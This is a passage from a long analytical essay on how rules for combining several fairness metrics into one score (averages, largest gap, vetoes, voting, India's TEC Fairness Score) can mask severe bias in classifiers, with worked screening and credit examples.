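$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} g_k^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

With p = 1 this is the average gap, with p = 2 it is the root mean square, and as p grows it approaches the largest gap. In a second paper, *Fair Enough*, Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2023) used this formula as a common framework for the rules that language-processing researchers had adopted, often without explaining why.

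Han and colleagues' framework has two steps, because a model that sorts biographies into professions has a true positive rate for every group in every profession. Researchers first combine the groups within each profession and then combine the professions, and they can choose a different exponent at each step. In their own experiments, Han and colleagues added up the groups' gaps with equal weight and then took the root mean square over the classes, to focus more on the least fair ones. They ask researchers to report both choices and the reason for each, along with the size of every group and whether the inputs are scores, gaps or ratios.

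The type of input matters for the same reason as with the geometric mean. A high exponent emphasizes large numbers, so it suits gaps. For scores such as accuracy, where low numbers are bad, the exponent should be low or negative.

In the screening example, the root mean square of the gaps is 0.165 for model A and 0.094 for model B. The square of this score equals the square of the average gap plus the variance of the gaps, so if two models have the same average gap, the one with more uneven gaps scores worse. The standard deviation of the gaps is 0.143 for model A and 0.038 for model B. A smaller gap on one test can still offset a larger gap on another, but how much it offsets depends on the sizes of the gaps. For model A, a small cut in the true-positive-rate gap lowers the root mean square about 17 times as much as an equal cut in the false-positive-rate gap.

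Any exponent above about 1.05, not only 2, changes the hospital's choice to B. The threshold is this low mainly because the original averages were close, so it is little evidence for any particular exponent. At p = 3 the scores are 0.220 and 0.098, and at p = 10 they are 0.334 and 0.112.

Adding tests also dilutes a severe gap under this rule, but more slowly. If one gap is g and all the others are zero, the combined score is g divided by the p-th root of K. With a lone gap of 0.40, the score no longer exceeds a limit of 0.1 once there are 4 tests for the average, 16 for the root mean square, and 1,024 for p = 5. For COMPAS, the root mean square of the eight gaps is 0.17. That would pass the limit of 0.2 that Yuan and Wang applied to single tests, although four of the gaps exceed it. With an exponent of 4, the combined score would be just over the limit.

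The data don't determine the right exponent, so a developer who is allowed to choose it after seeing the results has another way to influence the ranking. Han and colleagues also give a weighted version of the formula, but as printed it uses weights that sum to 1 and then also divides by the number of inputs. With p = 1, five equal gaps of 0.1 would combine to 0.02 instead of 0.1. An auditor who uses the weighted version should leave out the division.

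### The largest gap and weights by rank

If the combined score is the largest gap, small gaps on other tests cannot offset it. This score is 0.400 for model A, from the true positive rate, and 0.133 for model B, from the positive predictive value. Adding a test can never lower the score, and duplicating one does not change it, so a supplier cannot improve a bad score by adding tests.

However, scoring a model by its largest gap ignores the other five. A model with a gap of 0.133 on all six tests would tie with model B, even though model B's other gaps are all smaller. A developer who trains a model to reduce only the largest gap can let the other five grow until one of them overtakes it.

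Unequal base rates cause a worse problem. With the first example's base rates of 0.5 and 0.3, a perfect classifier has a gap of 0.20 in selection rates and none on the other five tests. The altered model from that example, which reached equalized odds only by adding false alarms, has a largest gap of 0.17, so a hospital using this rule would prefer it to a classifier that makes no mistakes. One unsuitable test on the list is enough to make the largest gap misleading. The average gap ranks the two models correctly, at 0.033 for the perfect classifier and 0.065 for the altered model.

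Ordered weighted averaging is a compromise between the two. The auditor sorts a model's gaps from smallest to largest and attaches the weights to the positions in that order:

$$\text{OWA} = \sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i\, g_{(i)}, \qquad g_{(1)} \le \dots \le g_{(K)}, \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1$$

Equal weights give the average gap, and putting all the weight on the last position gives the largest gap. If the largest gap gets half the weight and the other five share the rest equally, model A scores 0.209 and model B 0.105. Raising the weight on the largest gap from a sixth (16.7 percent) to only 18 percent is enough to give B the better score.

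The same formula can hide a severe gap completely. If the auditor puts all the weight on the middle positions, the result is the median gap, which is 0.022 for model A and 0.095 for model B. Statisticians often use a median to protect an estimate from outliers, but in a fairness audit an outlier may be the bias the auditor is looking for. The weights also apply to positions rather than tests, so a gap in accuracy counts as much as a gap of the same size in detection.

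### Counting tests and setting a veto

An auditor can instead set a limit ε and calculate the share of tests that exceed it:

$$\text{ind}_\varepsilon = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}(g_k > \varepsilon)$$

The symbol **1** stands for 1 if the condition in parentheses is true and 0 if it is false. This score is the easiest to explain to a layperson, but it depends heavily on the limit. At 0.2, model A exceeds the limit on one test and model B on none. At 0.05, A still exceeds it on one test, but B exceeds it on five. At 0.1, they tie with one each, but B would have two if the rule also counted gaps equal to the limit, because its gap in true positive rates is exactly 0.1.

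Counting failed tests ignores the size of each gap. The handbook criticizes country rankings that count indicators above a threshold for the same reason, since a country 30 percent above the mean gets the same credit as one 25 percent above it. In a fairness audit, a detection gap of 0.21 and one of 0.90 would each count as one failure. A developer who cannot bring a gap under the limit then has no reason to reduce it.

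A veto rejects a model if any gap exceeds the limit, which is the same as limiting the largest gap. With a limit of 0.2, the hospital rejects model A and keeps model B. Good results on other tests, however many, cannot offset a gap above the limit, so a veto prevents masking more reliably than a high exponent does, provided that the relevant test is included and the limit is low enough for the gap to exceed it.

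A veto does not rank the models that pass, and it may leave none. At a limit of 0.1, the hospital would have to reject both models. When base rates differ, the tests can conflict so that no model could pass them all. A veto on selection rates with any limit below 0.20 would reject even the perfect classifier above. The auditor can avoid this by vetoing only on tests that matter for the task, or by setting a separate limit for each test. Holistic AI's documentation lists a "fair area" and an ideal value for each metric, which gives auditors a starting point but does not justify the particular limit.

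A hospital can also use a veto to remove models with a severe gap, then rank the rest by their average. The average can still hide differences among the remaining models, but none larger than the veto's limits allow.

### Comparing the order and ignoring the size

Some auditors may object to any formula that trades one test against another. The most cautious alternative is to discard a model only if another candidate has a smaller gap on every test. A slightly broader rule also discards a model that ties with another candidate on some tests and has a larger gap on the rest. The models that remain form what economists and engineers call the Pareto frontier. Han and colleagues draw such frontiers for four methods of reducing bias, with accuracy on one axis and fairness on the other.

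This rule needs no weights, exponents or limits, and duplicate tests cannot affect it, but it often can't choose between models. Model A has smaller gaps on selection rate, false positive rate, positive predictive value and accuracy, and model B has smaller gaps on the other two, so the hospital keeps both. If the results of six tests were independent, the chance that one of two equally good models would beat the other on all six would be 1 in 32. With twenty tests it would be about 1 in 500,000. Real tests overlap, so the actual chance is higher, but a supplier can still keep a bad model from being eliminated by adding one test on which the model does slightly better than its rivals.

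Counting each test as a vote for the model with the smaller gap produces a decision. The handbook recommends a method of this kind, based on the work of the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet, for cases where success on one goal should not make up for failure on another. It compares every pair of countries and counts how many indicators favor each. For the screening models, this method chooses model A by four votes to two. Model A's disadvantage of 0.300 in true positive rates counts no more than its advantage of 0.071 in false positive rates, because each is one vote. The handbook calls the method non-compensatory because a large advantage on one indicator cannot offset a disadvantage on another, but it hides the severe gap as effectively as the average does.

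With more than two candidates, the auditor must also choose how to count the votes. In one of the handbook's examples, four countries are ranked on 21 indicators. Choosing the country with the most first places gives one winner, Borda's method, which gives points for each position, gives a second, and Condorcet's method, which compares countries in pairs, gives a third. The country with the most first places is last on 13 of the 21 indicators. Condorcet's method can produce a cycle, in which each of three candidates beats one of the others and none wins.

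### The same choice among groups within one test

Most fairness research on combining rules addresses a slightly different problem. In *Beyond Base Metric*, Monnier, George and colleagues (2026) study how to combine several groups' results on one test, such as the true positive rates of young white men, older non-white women and every other combination of age, race and sex. They call the statistic measured for each group the base metric and the rule for combining groups the meta-metric. Their formulas can also combine different tests if each test's gap replaces a gap between two groups.

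They divide the work into three steps. The first is comparison, either of every pair of groups or of each group with the mean. With eight groups, there are 28 pairs to compare but eight distances from the mean. The second is aggregation, which can use ordered weighted averages, the share of gaps over a limit, or a family of norms closely related to the generalized mean. Unlike that mean, a norm doesn't divide the sum of the powers by their number, but this doesn't affect a ranking as long as every model faces the same comparisons. The third is weighting, which is optional. An analyst might give small groups less weight because their results are noisy, or more because they are easily overlooked.

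When an auditor combines different tests, the comparison step has already produced one gap per test, so only the second and third steps remain. Mutual information, one of Monnier and colleagues' tools, measures how much knowing a person's group helps predict the model's decision. It can't be used to combine the tests because it is calculated from people's outcomes, not from a list of gaps.

Four invented sets of results, each covering four groups, show that the rules disagree. In each set, the lowest true positive rate is 0.1 and the highest is 0.9. In one set, a single group differs from three identical ones. In another, the groups form two blocks, and in a third they are spread out evenly. The largest gap between any two groups is 0.8 in all four sets, so a rule based on that gap scores them the same. Four other rules each ranked the sets differently. For any two sets, at least one rule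 favored the first and at least one favored the second.

They then trained seven standard models on UCI Adult, a dataset of US census records often used to predict income, and compared true positive rates across ten groups defined by sex and race. Each model was the fairest under at least one rule. One support vector classifier ranked first by the largest gap between any two groups but last by every count of pairs with a gap over a threshold. A decision tree did poorly under the norms but ranked first when they counted pairs with a gap over 0.2. Some of the ten groups may contain few high earners, so chance may explain part of the differences in ranking. But every rule used the same rates, so noise in them cannot explain why the rules rank the models differently.

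Monnier and colleagues also measured how often the rules disagree in general. They generated 1,000 random sets of results and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings match and −1 when one reverses the other. The correlations were between 0.73 and 0.87 with four groups, and between 0.49 and 0.79 with eight. Ignoring ties, two rules therefore order about 7 to 14 percent of pairs differently with four groups, and about 11 to 26 percent with eight. In one comparison, two rules ranked the same set of results 853 places apart out of 1,000. Real candidate models tend to resemble one another more than random results do, so these figures are better evidence of how disagreement grows with the number of groups than of how large it would be in an actual audit.

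They advise deciding first which pattern of inequality would be worst. For criminal justice, where the main concern might be that one group faces a much higher risk of wrongful imprisonment, they suggest counting only large gaps. For broad inequality in income, they suggest adding up all the gaps, because many small differences matter there. By this reasoning, the average gap is defensible for someone who worries about many small disparities and is willing to accept an isolated severe one, which would rarely be true of a hospital screening for a serious disease.

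The argument for adding up gaps is also weaker across tests than across groups. Differences in true positive rates between ten groups all measure the same harm, so their total has a fairly clear meaning. The sum of a detection gap and an accuracy gap is harder to interpret, because the two measure different harms to overlapping sets of people.

### Two rules in use

In 2019 Jigsaw, a unit of Google, held a contest to build models that detect toxic comments without bias against the groups the comments mention. Earlier models had wrongly flagged harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man." According to Jigsaw's slides for the Data Council conference, more than 3,000 teams took part.

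The contest scored each model by AUC, the chance that the model scores a random toxic comment higher than a random harmless one. It calculated AUC for all comments and then ran three tests for each of nine identities, such as Muslim, female or Black. The first test uses only comments that mention the identity. The second compares harmless comments that mention it with toxic ones that do not, so a low result means the model is too harsh on mentions of the identity. The third compares toxic comments that mention it with harmless ones that do not, so a low result means the model is too lenient on them.

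*MAFIA* (2024), a paper on reducing bias in language models, gives the formula for the final score:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{4}\,\text{AUC}_{\text{overall}} + \frac{1}{4}\sum_{a=1}^{3}\left(\frac{1}{9}\sum_{s=1}^{9} m_{s,a}^{-5}\right)^{-1/5}$$

Here m is the AUC for identity s on test a. The grading code in MLE-bench, OpenAI's collection of machine learning contests for testing AI agents, uses the same exponent and weights. The exponent of −5 emphasizes the identities with the lowest AUCs, but the formula then takes a plain average of the three tests and the overall AUC.

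Suppose a model scores 0.95 on everything except the second test for one identity, where it scores 0.60, not far above the 0.50 of random guessing. A plain average of the nine identities on that test would be 0.911. Using the exponent of −5 lowers the result to 0.827, which shows the problem much more clearly. But averaging this with the other three parts raises the final score to 0.919, only about 0.03 below that of a model with no such problem.

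The second and third tests also tend to offset each other. If a model adds the same amount to the toxicity score of every comment that mentions gay people, its result on the second test falls and its result on the third rises. Its result on the first test does not change, because the order of those comments stays the same. In a combined score, the gain on the third test can therefore hide part of the bias that prompted the contest.

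The results in *MAFIA* show how hard it is to tell from the final score which kind of bias has changed. BERT, a widely used language model, averaged 0.86 on the second test and 0.92 on the third, with a final score of 0.88. The paper's own method raised the final score to 0.89. The average on the third test rose to 0.95, but the average on the second test, which detects the false alarms that had worried Jigsaw, stayed at 0.86.

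Software defaults can also set the combining rule, with even less notice. AutoMLx, a machine learning library from Oracle, compares each group with the rest of the population and combines the results. According to Oracle's *Fairness* documentation, the default in version 23.1.1 was to take ratios and return the largest, and version 23.2.0 changed the defaults to differences and their mean. Suppose four groups' selection rates differ from the rest by 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.30. The largest difference is 0.30, but the mean difference is 0.09. An auditor who upgraded the library without setting these options would get a different score for an unchanged model. With only two groups, each is the rest of the population for the other, so the maximum and the mean are always the same. A check on just men and women would therefore not reveal the change in the combining rule.

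### Publishing every result

Both versions of Oracle's library also let the user turn off the combining step and see the result for each group. Some researchers think this should be the normal practice. *More checks make AI fairer* (Schwarz, 2024) describes a paper in which Angelina Wang, Aaron Hertzmann and Olga Russakovsky argue for suites of separate measurements instead of a single leaderboard number. One of their examples is a system that infers people's gender to write image captions. Blind users may want that information, while transgender and non-binary people may not want a machine to guess it. Separate results let each group find the system that suits it, which a single score cannot do.

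Monnier and colleagues reply that large tables are hard to interpret and that organizations often need one number to select a model or check compliance, especially in automated systems where nobody reviews each case. India's national standard rests on a similar view. The OECD describes composite indexes as easier to interpret than many separate indicators, but also as easy to misinterpret when users cannot see how they were made. Even when every result is published, someone still has to make a decision. A hospital manager facing 24 results for four models may average them or pick the result that supports a choice already made. Wang and Russakovsky are still studying how many tests a suite needs, how to present the results and who should evaluate them.

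A developer can publish the separate results alongside a combined score, which takes almost no extra work once the tests are done. The published results should include each group's rates or counts as well as the gaps, because gaps alone cannot show when a disparity has shrunk only because one group became worse off. In the first example, the altered model beats the original on the average gap, the root mean square and the largest gap for exactly this reason.

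## A national standard that gives fairness one score

India's national standard for AI fairness uses both separate test results and a combined score. An auditor sets limits for the individual tests, runs them, and then calculates one score for the whole system. The Telecommunication Engineering Centre (TEC), the technical arm of India's Department of Telecommunications, wrote the standard after a public consultation. Indian Bureaucracy's *TEC initiates fairness assessment of AI/ Machine Learning Systems* describes the original plan as a voluntary assessment meant to build public trust. TEC issued the final version, TEC 57050:2023, on July 7, 2023, according to OpenGov Asia. The combined score comes from the 2022 paper by TEC official Avinash Agarwal and colleagues.

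### Three steps and a certificate

The 2025 paper by Agarwal and colleagues, which proposes extensions to the standard, describes a three-step assessment. First, the auditor completes a questionnaire about where bias might enter the system and uses it to rate the risk as high, medium or low. The rating helps determine how much test data the auditor needs and how large a disparity is acceptable. Next, the auditor chooses fairness tests that suit the system's use and sets limits for them. Finally, the auditor runs the tests for attributes such as race, gender and age, under several scenarios, and calculates the combined scores.

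*Nishpaksh* (Prakash, Prasad and Agarwal, 2026) presents a web-based tool that carries out these steps. Its questionnaire covers seven areas, each rated from 1 to 5. Some questions concern the data and the model, while others ask whether human reviewers reduce or amplify bias, or whether the people the system is used on differ from those in its training data. The tool also estimates a 95 percent confidence interval for its results by resampling the data. Neither the questionnaire ratings nor the confidence interval affects the fairness score, which depends only on the test results.

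It is not yet settled who will certify systems. The 2022 paper called for a neutral agency, while Nishpaksh produces reports for both independent auditors and developers who certify themselves. *A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025) describes India's certification ecosystem as "evolving" and mentions continuing discussions about independent assessment labs. TEC has signed agreements with Amrita University and the Indraprastha Institute of Information Technology in Delhi to develop assessment tools and a certification framework.

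The 2022 paper's certification procedure includes a pass mark for single tests. This is a tolerance band of 0.1 on either side of parity, though according to the paper the width should depend on the use. The auditor checks whether each test falls inside the band and then calculates the combined scores. The certificate can then follow "based on the above observations." The procedure has no rule for a system with a good combined score and one test far outside the band, which is the case where masking matters.

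### The Bias Index and the Fairness Score

The calculation has two stages. The Bias Index covers one protected attribute, meaning a characteristic such as race or sex on which the auditor compares groups. With n tests, the index for attribute i is

$$\text{BI}_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(M_{ij} - M'_j\right)^2}$$

Here M_ij is the result of test j for that attribute, and M′_j is its parity value. The index is therefore the root mean square of the gaps. The Fairness Score applies the root mean square again, to the Bias Indexes of all m attributes, and subtracts the result from 1:

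$$\text{FS} = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\text{BI}_i^2}$$

In the 2022 paper, a system counts as unbiased for an attribute if its Bias Index for that attribute is at most 0.1, and as fair overall if its Fairness Score is at least 0.9.

In the screening example, the Bias Indexes are the root mean squares already calculated, 0.165 for model A and 0.094 for model B. If the hospital tests only this attribute, model A fails with a Fairness Score of 0.835 and model B passes with 0.906.

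The second stage can undo this. Suppose groups 1 and 2 differ by ethnicity, and the hospital also compares men with women and finds no gap on any test. Model A's score then rises to 0.884, and each further attribute with no gaps raises it again.

| Attributes tested for model A | Fairness Score | At least 0.9? |
|---|---|---|
| Ethnicity | 0.835 | No |
| Ethnicity and one attribute with no gaps | 0.884 | No |
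| Ethnicity and two attributes with no gaps | 0.905 | Yes |
| Ethnicity and nine attributes with no gaps | 0.948 | Yes |

In every row, model A misses half the ill people in group 2. When only one attribute shows bias, the Fairness Score is 1 − BI/√m, where BI is that attribute's Bias Index and m is the number of attributes tested. A supplier can therefore improve the score by testing more attributes on which the model does well. A plain mean of the Bias Indexes would be even more lenient, giving model A a score of 0.918 with just one added attribute.

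The two stages together can also hide a larger gap than either could alone. If only one test for one attribute shows a gap, the system passes as long as that gap is at most 0.1 × √(mn). The largest gap that can pass is 0.22 with five tests and one attribute, and 0.39 with five tests and three attributes, which is nearly as large as model A's gap in detection.

The Bias Indexes themselves do not change when the auditor adds attributes, so a certificate that listed them would still show 0.165 for ethnicity. The 2022 paper recommends them for this purpose, because a system can be biased for some attributes and fair for others. An auditor could go further and certify a system only if its worst Bias Index is within the limit, so that testing more attributes could never help a supplier pass.

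### The published results

Agarwal and colleagues tried the formulas on three public datasets: the UCI Adult census data, the German credit records, and data on health insurance customers, for whom the model had to predict who would also want vehicle insurance. They trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, on 85 percent of each dataset and tested it on the rest. For some versions, they first balanced the training data so that both groups had the same rate of favorable outcomes.

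They ran five tests. Two use only the training data and compare the groups' rates of favorable outcomes, one as a difference and one as a ratio. The other three use the model's decisions to measure the difference in true positive rates, the difference in false positive rates, and the signed average odds difference.

| Dataset | Bias Index | Fairness Score |
|---|---|---|
| UCI Adult, original | Race 0.186, sex 0.311, marital status 0.495 | 0.646 |
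| UCI Adult, balanced by sex | Race 0.201, sex 0.045, marital status 0.473 | 0.703 |
| UCI Adult, balanced by race | Race 0.049, sex 0.304, marital status 0.521 | 0.651 |
| UCI Adult, balanced by marital status | Race 0.165, sex 0.069, marital status 0.063 | 0.891 |
| German credit, original | Sex 0.104 | 0.896 |
| German credit, balanced by sex | Sex 0.086 | 0.914 |
| Health insurance, original | Sex 0.112 | 0.888 |

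Only the balanced German credit version reaches 0.9, and the paper concludes that balancing dealt with the gender bias in those records. But the model's decisions became less equal. Among people who were bad credit risks, the original model approved men 13.3 percentage points more often than women. After balancing, the gap was 16.7 points, well outside the paper's tolerance band. The gap in true positive rates also grew, from 6.8 points in favor of men to 8.9 points in favor of women.

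The score rose because balancing the training data guarantees a gap of zero on both training-data tests. Those tests supply two of the five results, and they don't measure how the model treats people. If the auditor applies the same formula only to the three tests of the model's decisions, the score falls from 0.896 before balancing to 0.888 after. The German data covers only 1,000 people, so the error rates come from a small test set and chance may explain some of the change, but these results are still no evidence that the decisions became fairer.

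If a developer refuses to share its training data, the 2022 procedure allows the certifier to skip the two training-data tests and say so on the certificate. Skipping them would lower the balanced German credit model's score from 0.914, a pass, to 0.888, a failure, without changing any of the model's decisions.

After the researchers balanced the census data by marital status, the Bias Index for race was still 0.165, the same as model A's. The second stage of averaging combined it with low indexes for sex and marital status, which raised the Fairness Score to 0.891, just short of a pass. One more attribute with no gaps would bring the score to 0.905. Balancing by race worsened the index for marital status from 0.495 to 0.521, yet the overall score rose slightly.

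### Measuring from a baseline

The formula in the Nishpaksh paper by Prakash and colleagues looks almost identical to the one above, but M′_j is the result that a "baseline fair model" gets on the same test, instead of the parity value used in the 2022 paper. The index therefore measures how much a model differs from the baseline, which is the same as bias only if the baseline has no gaps.

Their experiment shows what can go wrong. They trained three logistic regression models on the COMPAS data. The baseline had a constraint meant to enforce demographic parity. The other two had no such constraint and used features related to race or to gender. The first five rows below give the published results, which would all be 0 at parity. The last two rows give the two versions of the Bias Index calculated from those results.

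| | Baseline | Racial bias model | Gender bias model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection-rate difference | 0.187 | 0.106 | −0.287 |
| Selection-rate ratio minus 1 | 0.753 | 0.368 | −0.699 |
| True-positive-rate difference | 0.226 | 0.094 | −0.368 |
| Average odds difference | 0.176 | 0.074 | −0.273 |
| Equalized odds | 0.176 | 0.074 | 0.273 |
| Bias Index, from parity | 0.378 | 0.182 | 0.414 |
| Bias Index, from the baseline | 0 | 0.196 | 0.761 |

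Prakash and colleagues' own figures show that the baseline is further from parity than the racial bias model on all five tests, with gaps about twice as large or more, yet they describe it as the model closest to parity. Because the index is measured from the baseline, the baseline gets a perfect 0, while the racial bias model, whose gaps are smaller, gets 0.196. A model with no gaps at all would get an even worse index, 0.378, so a developer who removed every disparity would lower the system's Fairness Score.

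The table does not show which attribute each column concerns. If the baseline column compares men with women and the racial bias column compares white defendants with others, the two columns can't be used to tell which model is fairer. The formula would still be flawed, because a baseline with a selection-rate difference of 0.187 is not at parity, whichever attribute it concerns. The paper reports no Bias Index or Fairness Score for this experiment, so it is unclear whether the software measures from the baseline or from parity. An auditor can avoid the problem by using the 2022 definition.

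### Ratios and differences in the same formula

Both papers put ratios and differences into one index, as if a gap of 0.2 meant the same thing on either scale. In the health insurance training data, for example, about 13.8 percent of men and 10.4 percent of women wanted vehicle insurance. These rates pass the difference test, because they differ by only 0.034 and the tolerance is 0.1, but they fail the ratio test by a wide margin, because their ratio is 0.752, which is 0.248 below 1.

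The ratio's gap is about 7 times as large as the difference's, and squaring raises that to about 52 times. The ratio test supplies 98 percent of the total squared distance for this dataset. The resulting Fairness Score of 0.888 is too low to count as fair, yet Agarwal and colleagues report no significant bias in this dataset. That is a reasonable reading of the other four tests, but it contradicts their score. Without the ratio test, the score would be 0.981. If the developer withheld the training data, leaving only the three tests of the model's decisions, it would be 0.991.

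In Nishpaksh's results, the ratio accounts for 79 percent of the squared distance from parity for the baseline and 81 percent for the racial bias model. The paper also lists the unadjusted ratio as a sixth test, but the table omits it. It is as far from parity as the ratio minus 1, so including it would raise the ratio's share to nearly 90 percent. The equalized odds row is another duplicate, with values the same size as the average odds difference in the row above. The paper defines equalized odds as the sum of the two absolute differences in error rates, which must be at least twice the size of the average odds difference, so the table seems to report an average instead.

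It also matters that Nishpaksh divides the privileged group's selection rate by the unprivileged group's. Those rates are about 44 and 25 percent for the baseline, and about 12 and 41 percent for the gender bias model. The gender bias model's disparity is 10 points larger, yet its ratio is closer to 1, the value for parity (0.699 away, compared with 0.753). This happens because the ratio can fall at most 1 below parity but can rise above it without limit. If the privileged group's rate were 30 percent and the other group's 5 percent, the ratio would be 6. With five tests and one attribute, the Fairness Score would then be below −1, although it is supposed to range from 0 to 1.

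The 2022 paper inverts the ratio, dividing the unprivileged group's rate by the privileged group's. Suppose the hospital treats group 2 as unprivileged and adds the ratio of selection rates to its six tests.

| How the auditor calculates the ratio | Model A's Fairness Score | Model B's Fairness Score | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ratio, six tests only | 0.835 | 0.906 | B |
| Group 2 divided by group 1 | 0.774 | 0.758 | A |
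| Group 1 divided by group 2 | 0.664 | 0.834 | B |

The hospital's choice now depends on which group's selection rate the auditor puts on top of the fraction. The added test provides no new information, since the six tests already include the difference between the same two rates. Selection rates can be reported as a difference or a ratio, but the simplest remedy is to include only one of these in the score, along with other tests on the same scale.

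### Comparability and public trust

A national score could still be useful. Agarwal and colleagues compare it to website security audits, in which designated agencies certify a site against accepted benchmarks. Someone buying a certified website does not have to repeat the audit. A small clinic could likewise ask every supplier for a fairness certificate, even if no one on its staff knew what a false positive rate was. A shared scale would also make it harder for suppliers to invent their own measures and claim to have met them.

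Fairness Scores are comparable only if everyone runs the same tests on the same attributes. According to the 2022 paper, auditors may use different metrics for other systems and still compare their scores, but this is too optimistic. Model A scores 0.835 on the six tests, but 0.976 if its supplier uses only selection rate, positive predictive value and accuracy. It would then look much fairer than Model B, which scores 0.906 on all six. This standard sensibly lets auditors choose tests to suit the task, so its scores can support comparisons between systems for the same task but not across all AI systems.

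BSA (2023), a lobby group whose members include IBM, Microsoft and Oracle, raised a related objection before the standard was final. It supported the goal of fairness but called the draft too prescriptive. It pointed out that the draft accepts that the right metrics depend on context, yet still sets out how to score and test for bias. BSA wanted TEC to explain instead how to choose relevant metrics, and to limit the standard to high-risk systems so that a speech-to-text tool would not face the same requirements as software for an operating theater.

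BSA's objection to fixed scoring is good, though its members would also benefit from lighter rules. Its preference for self-assessment is harder to accept, because a developer that assesses itself can choose the tests, the attributes and the direction of each ratio, and each choice can raise a biased system's score above 0.9. BSA did identify real problems with outside audits. It argued that AI auditors have no professional body to train or govern them, that the quality of their work would probably depend on its price, and that giving them sensitive data creates privacy risks. It also said the standard would stop being truly voluntary if regulators in some sectors required outside certification, which the draft allowed for.

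nasscom (2023), India's technology industry association, was more favorable. It welcomed uniform metrics but doubted that one standard could apply across sectors, since fairness depends on the field and the use. It asked TEC to work with the telecommunications, securities and banking regulators, and to try the draft on the government's own systems. Its examples were Digi Yatra, which handles airport passengers, and the faceless assessment of income tax. It also warned that the notes printed beside the risk questionnaire could prejudice the auditor.

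nasscom further suggested that products might carry a label based on the fairness score, so that users would know more about what they were buying. A label is where masking would do the most harm, because its readers would see the least detail. A patient in group 2 who saw a score of 0.905 on model A would have no way to learn that it misses half the ill people in that group. A label that showed the largest gap, or at least the worst Bias Index, would take up no more space.

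### Images, text and language models

The standard mainly covers tabular data and supervised models, which learn from examples with known answers. In a 2025 paper, Agarwal and colleagues propose extending it to images, free text and large language models. For images, auditors could turn visual features into a table and check whether each demographic group appears in proportion. They could also test whether a classifier can tell which dataset an image came from, which would suggest that each dataset has its own peculiarities. Another option is to use saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced a prediction.

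For text, the paper proposes the Word Embedding Association Test. Language software represents words as lists of numbers, and the test measures whether words such as "engineer" are closer to "he" than to "she." A related test does this for whole sentences. Auditors could also swap the gendered words in a set of sentences and check whether a model performs equally well on both versions. For language models, they could compare the probabilities the model assigns to paired sentences that differ only in the group mentioned, or check the text it generates for differences in tone.

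The swap test would fit the existing formulas easily because it gives a difference between two accuracy rates. But researchers usually report the word association test as an effect size between −2 and 2, so combining it with differences in error rates would cause the same problem that ratios already cause. A saliency map gives no number, so someone has to look at it and decide whether the model relied on the right part of the image.

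## Weighting the tests by what the task is for

In screening for a serious disease, a missed illness usually does more harm than a false alarm. When a court uses a risk score to decide whom to detain, a false alarm can put someone in jail who would not have reoffended. An average that gives every test the same weight treats these tasks alike. Auditors can instead give more weight to the tests that measure the more harmful errors in each task.

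### Punitive and assistive tasks

*Aequitas* (Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues, 2018), a paper on an audit toolkit from the University of Chicago, divides tasks by what happens to the people a model marks positive. In a punitive task, they face something harmful, such as a housing inspection that can end in fines. False positives do the damage, so the auditor should compare false positive rates or false discovery rates. In an assistive task, they get help, such as housing support for people at risk of homelessness. The people the model misses are the ones who suffer, so the auditor should compare false negative rates or false omission rates. The false omission rate is the share of people the model marks negative who are in fact positive, or 1 minus the negative predictive value.

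In the screening example, this distinction is enough to choose between the models without assigning weights. If a positive mark helps people, the relevant gaps are in true positive rates (0.400 for model A, 0.100 for model B) and negative predictive values (0.021 and 0.007), and model B has the smaller gap on both. If the same two models selected people for detention, the relevant gaps would be in false positive rates (0.023 and 0.095) and positive predictive values (0.002 and 0.133), and model A would have the smaller gap on both.

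Oracle's documentation gives similar advice. Its assistive example is a model that picks job applicants for interviews, and its punitive example is one that labels loan applicants as high risk. The name of a test can mislead, because its meaning depends on which outcome is coded as positive. A reliable borrower whom a bank wrongly refuses is a false positive if the bank codes "high risk" as positive, but a false negative if it codes "will repay" as positive. An auditor who moves a false positive test from the first system to the second will therefore check borrowers who were wrongly approved instead of those who were wrongly refused.

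Some tasks are hard to classify as assistive or punitive. Saleiro and colleagues audited a system that predicts which police officers are at risk of an adverse incident with the public, so that their department can offer training or counseling. They compared false discovery rates and false omission rates. When police use face recognition to find a suspect, a false positive can lead to a wrongful arrest and a false negative can leave a suspect at large. The hospital's task becomes less clearly assistive if a positive result leads to a risky biopsy.

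Classifying a task as punitive may also leave several tests that disagree. Both the false positive rate and positive predictive value concern false positives, but in Yuan and Wang's audit of COMPAS, the gap was 0.22 on the first and 0.06 on the second. For detention, the false positive rate has a good claim to priority because it measures harm to people who would not have reoffended. But Chouldechova's identity shows that it also tends to be higher in groups with a higher base rate, so giving it priority does not settle the dispute over COMPAS.

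### The fairness tree

Saleiro and colleagues asked data scientists and policymakers to try their toolkit before its release. Both groups complained that it offered too many metrics and no guidance on which ones suited a real problem. The team then worked with policymakers to design a "fairness tree," a chart of questions that ends in a recommended test. Dataiku, a data science software company, recommends the tree as a starting point in *Concept*, its lesson on group fairness.

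One branch of the tree leads to the test that Saleiro and colleagues used for a large US city. The city wanted to prevent reoffending among about 400,000 people who had repeated contact with the criminal justice system, and it could offer tailored help to 150 of them. Because the city would use the predictions to help people, the tree led to tests based on false negatives. The team chose the false omission rate over the false negative rate because the city could help only a tiny share of the group.

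They presumably rejected the false negative rate because it would have been close to 1 for every large group. Picking people at random would have found a future reoffender 4.4 percent of the time, which implies about 17,600 reoffenders. With 150 places, even a perfect model would miss more than 99 percent of them.

The false omission rate was 5.6 percent for African Americans and 3.5 percent for white people, a ratio of 1.6. This gap mostly reflects different base rates, although Saleiro and colleagues read it as a bias in the model. Removing 150 people from 400,000 barely changes the share of reoffenders among those who remain. The published figures imply that the data included about 90,000 African Americans. If the city had given them all 150 places and every choice had been correct, their false omission rate would have fallen only to about 5.5 percent, so no model could have passed this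 test.

It is better to compare how likely people who would reoffend are to get a place. The model selected about 0.055 percent of African Americans and 0.028 percent of white people. Dividing these shares by the false omission rates, which here nearly equal the base rates, gives about 10 places per 1,000 reoffenders for African Americans and 8 for white people. By this measure the model slightly favored African Americans, but it selected only about 15 white people, so chance could explain the difference. The tree led to the error that mattered, but the test at the end of the branch could not show whether the model distributed help fairly.

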